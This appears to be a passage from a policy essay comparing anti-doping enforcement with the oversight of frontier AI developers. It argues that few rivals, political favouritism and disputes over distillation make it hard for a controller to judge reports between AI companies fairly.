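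Frontier AI also has very few competitors. A testing agency can learn from thousands of athletes how often accusations turn out to be true, whereas a controller of frontier AI might see only a handful of reports in several years. It could not vary its rate of investigation across groups of similar companies to find out what an absence of reports means. With so few rivals, the accused company can often guess which one reported it, and each rival gains a noticeable share of whatever the accused loses.

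Finally, the controller in the doping model gains equally from catching either athlete, whereas governments have favourites among AI developers. The agencies behind the September advisory describe distillation as a threat to American technological leadership, which gives them a reason to believe accusations against Chinese companies. They also say that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, so an American developer could hardly expect a fair hearing from it. Within the United States, the government acted against Anthropic during a quarrel with the company. Amodei's plan includes the possibility of a global body to set standards for testing models before release, but he expects that it will be hard to get the United States and its adversaries to agree to such tests. Until they do, a developer that accuses a foreign rival will usually have to take its case to a government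 that favours one side.
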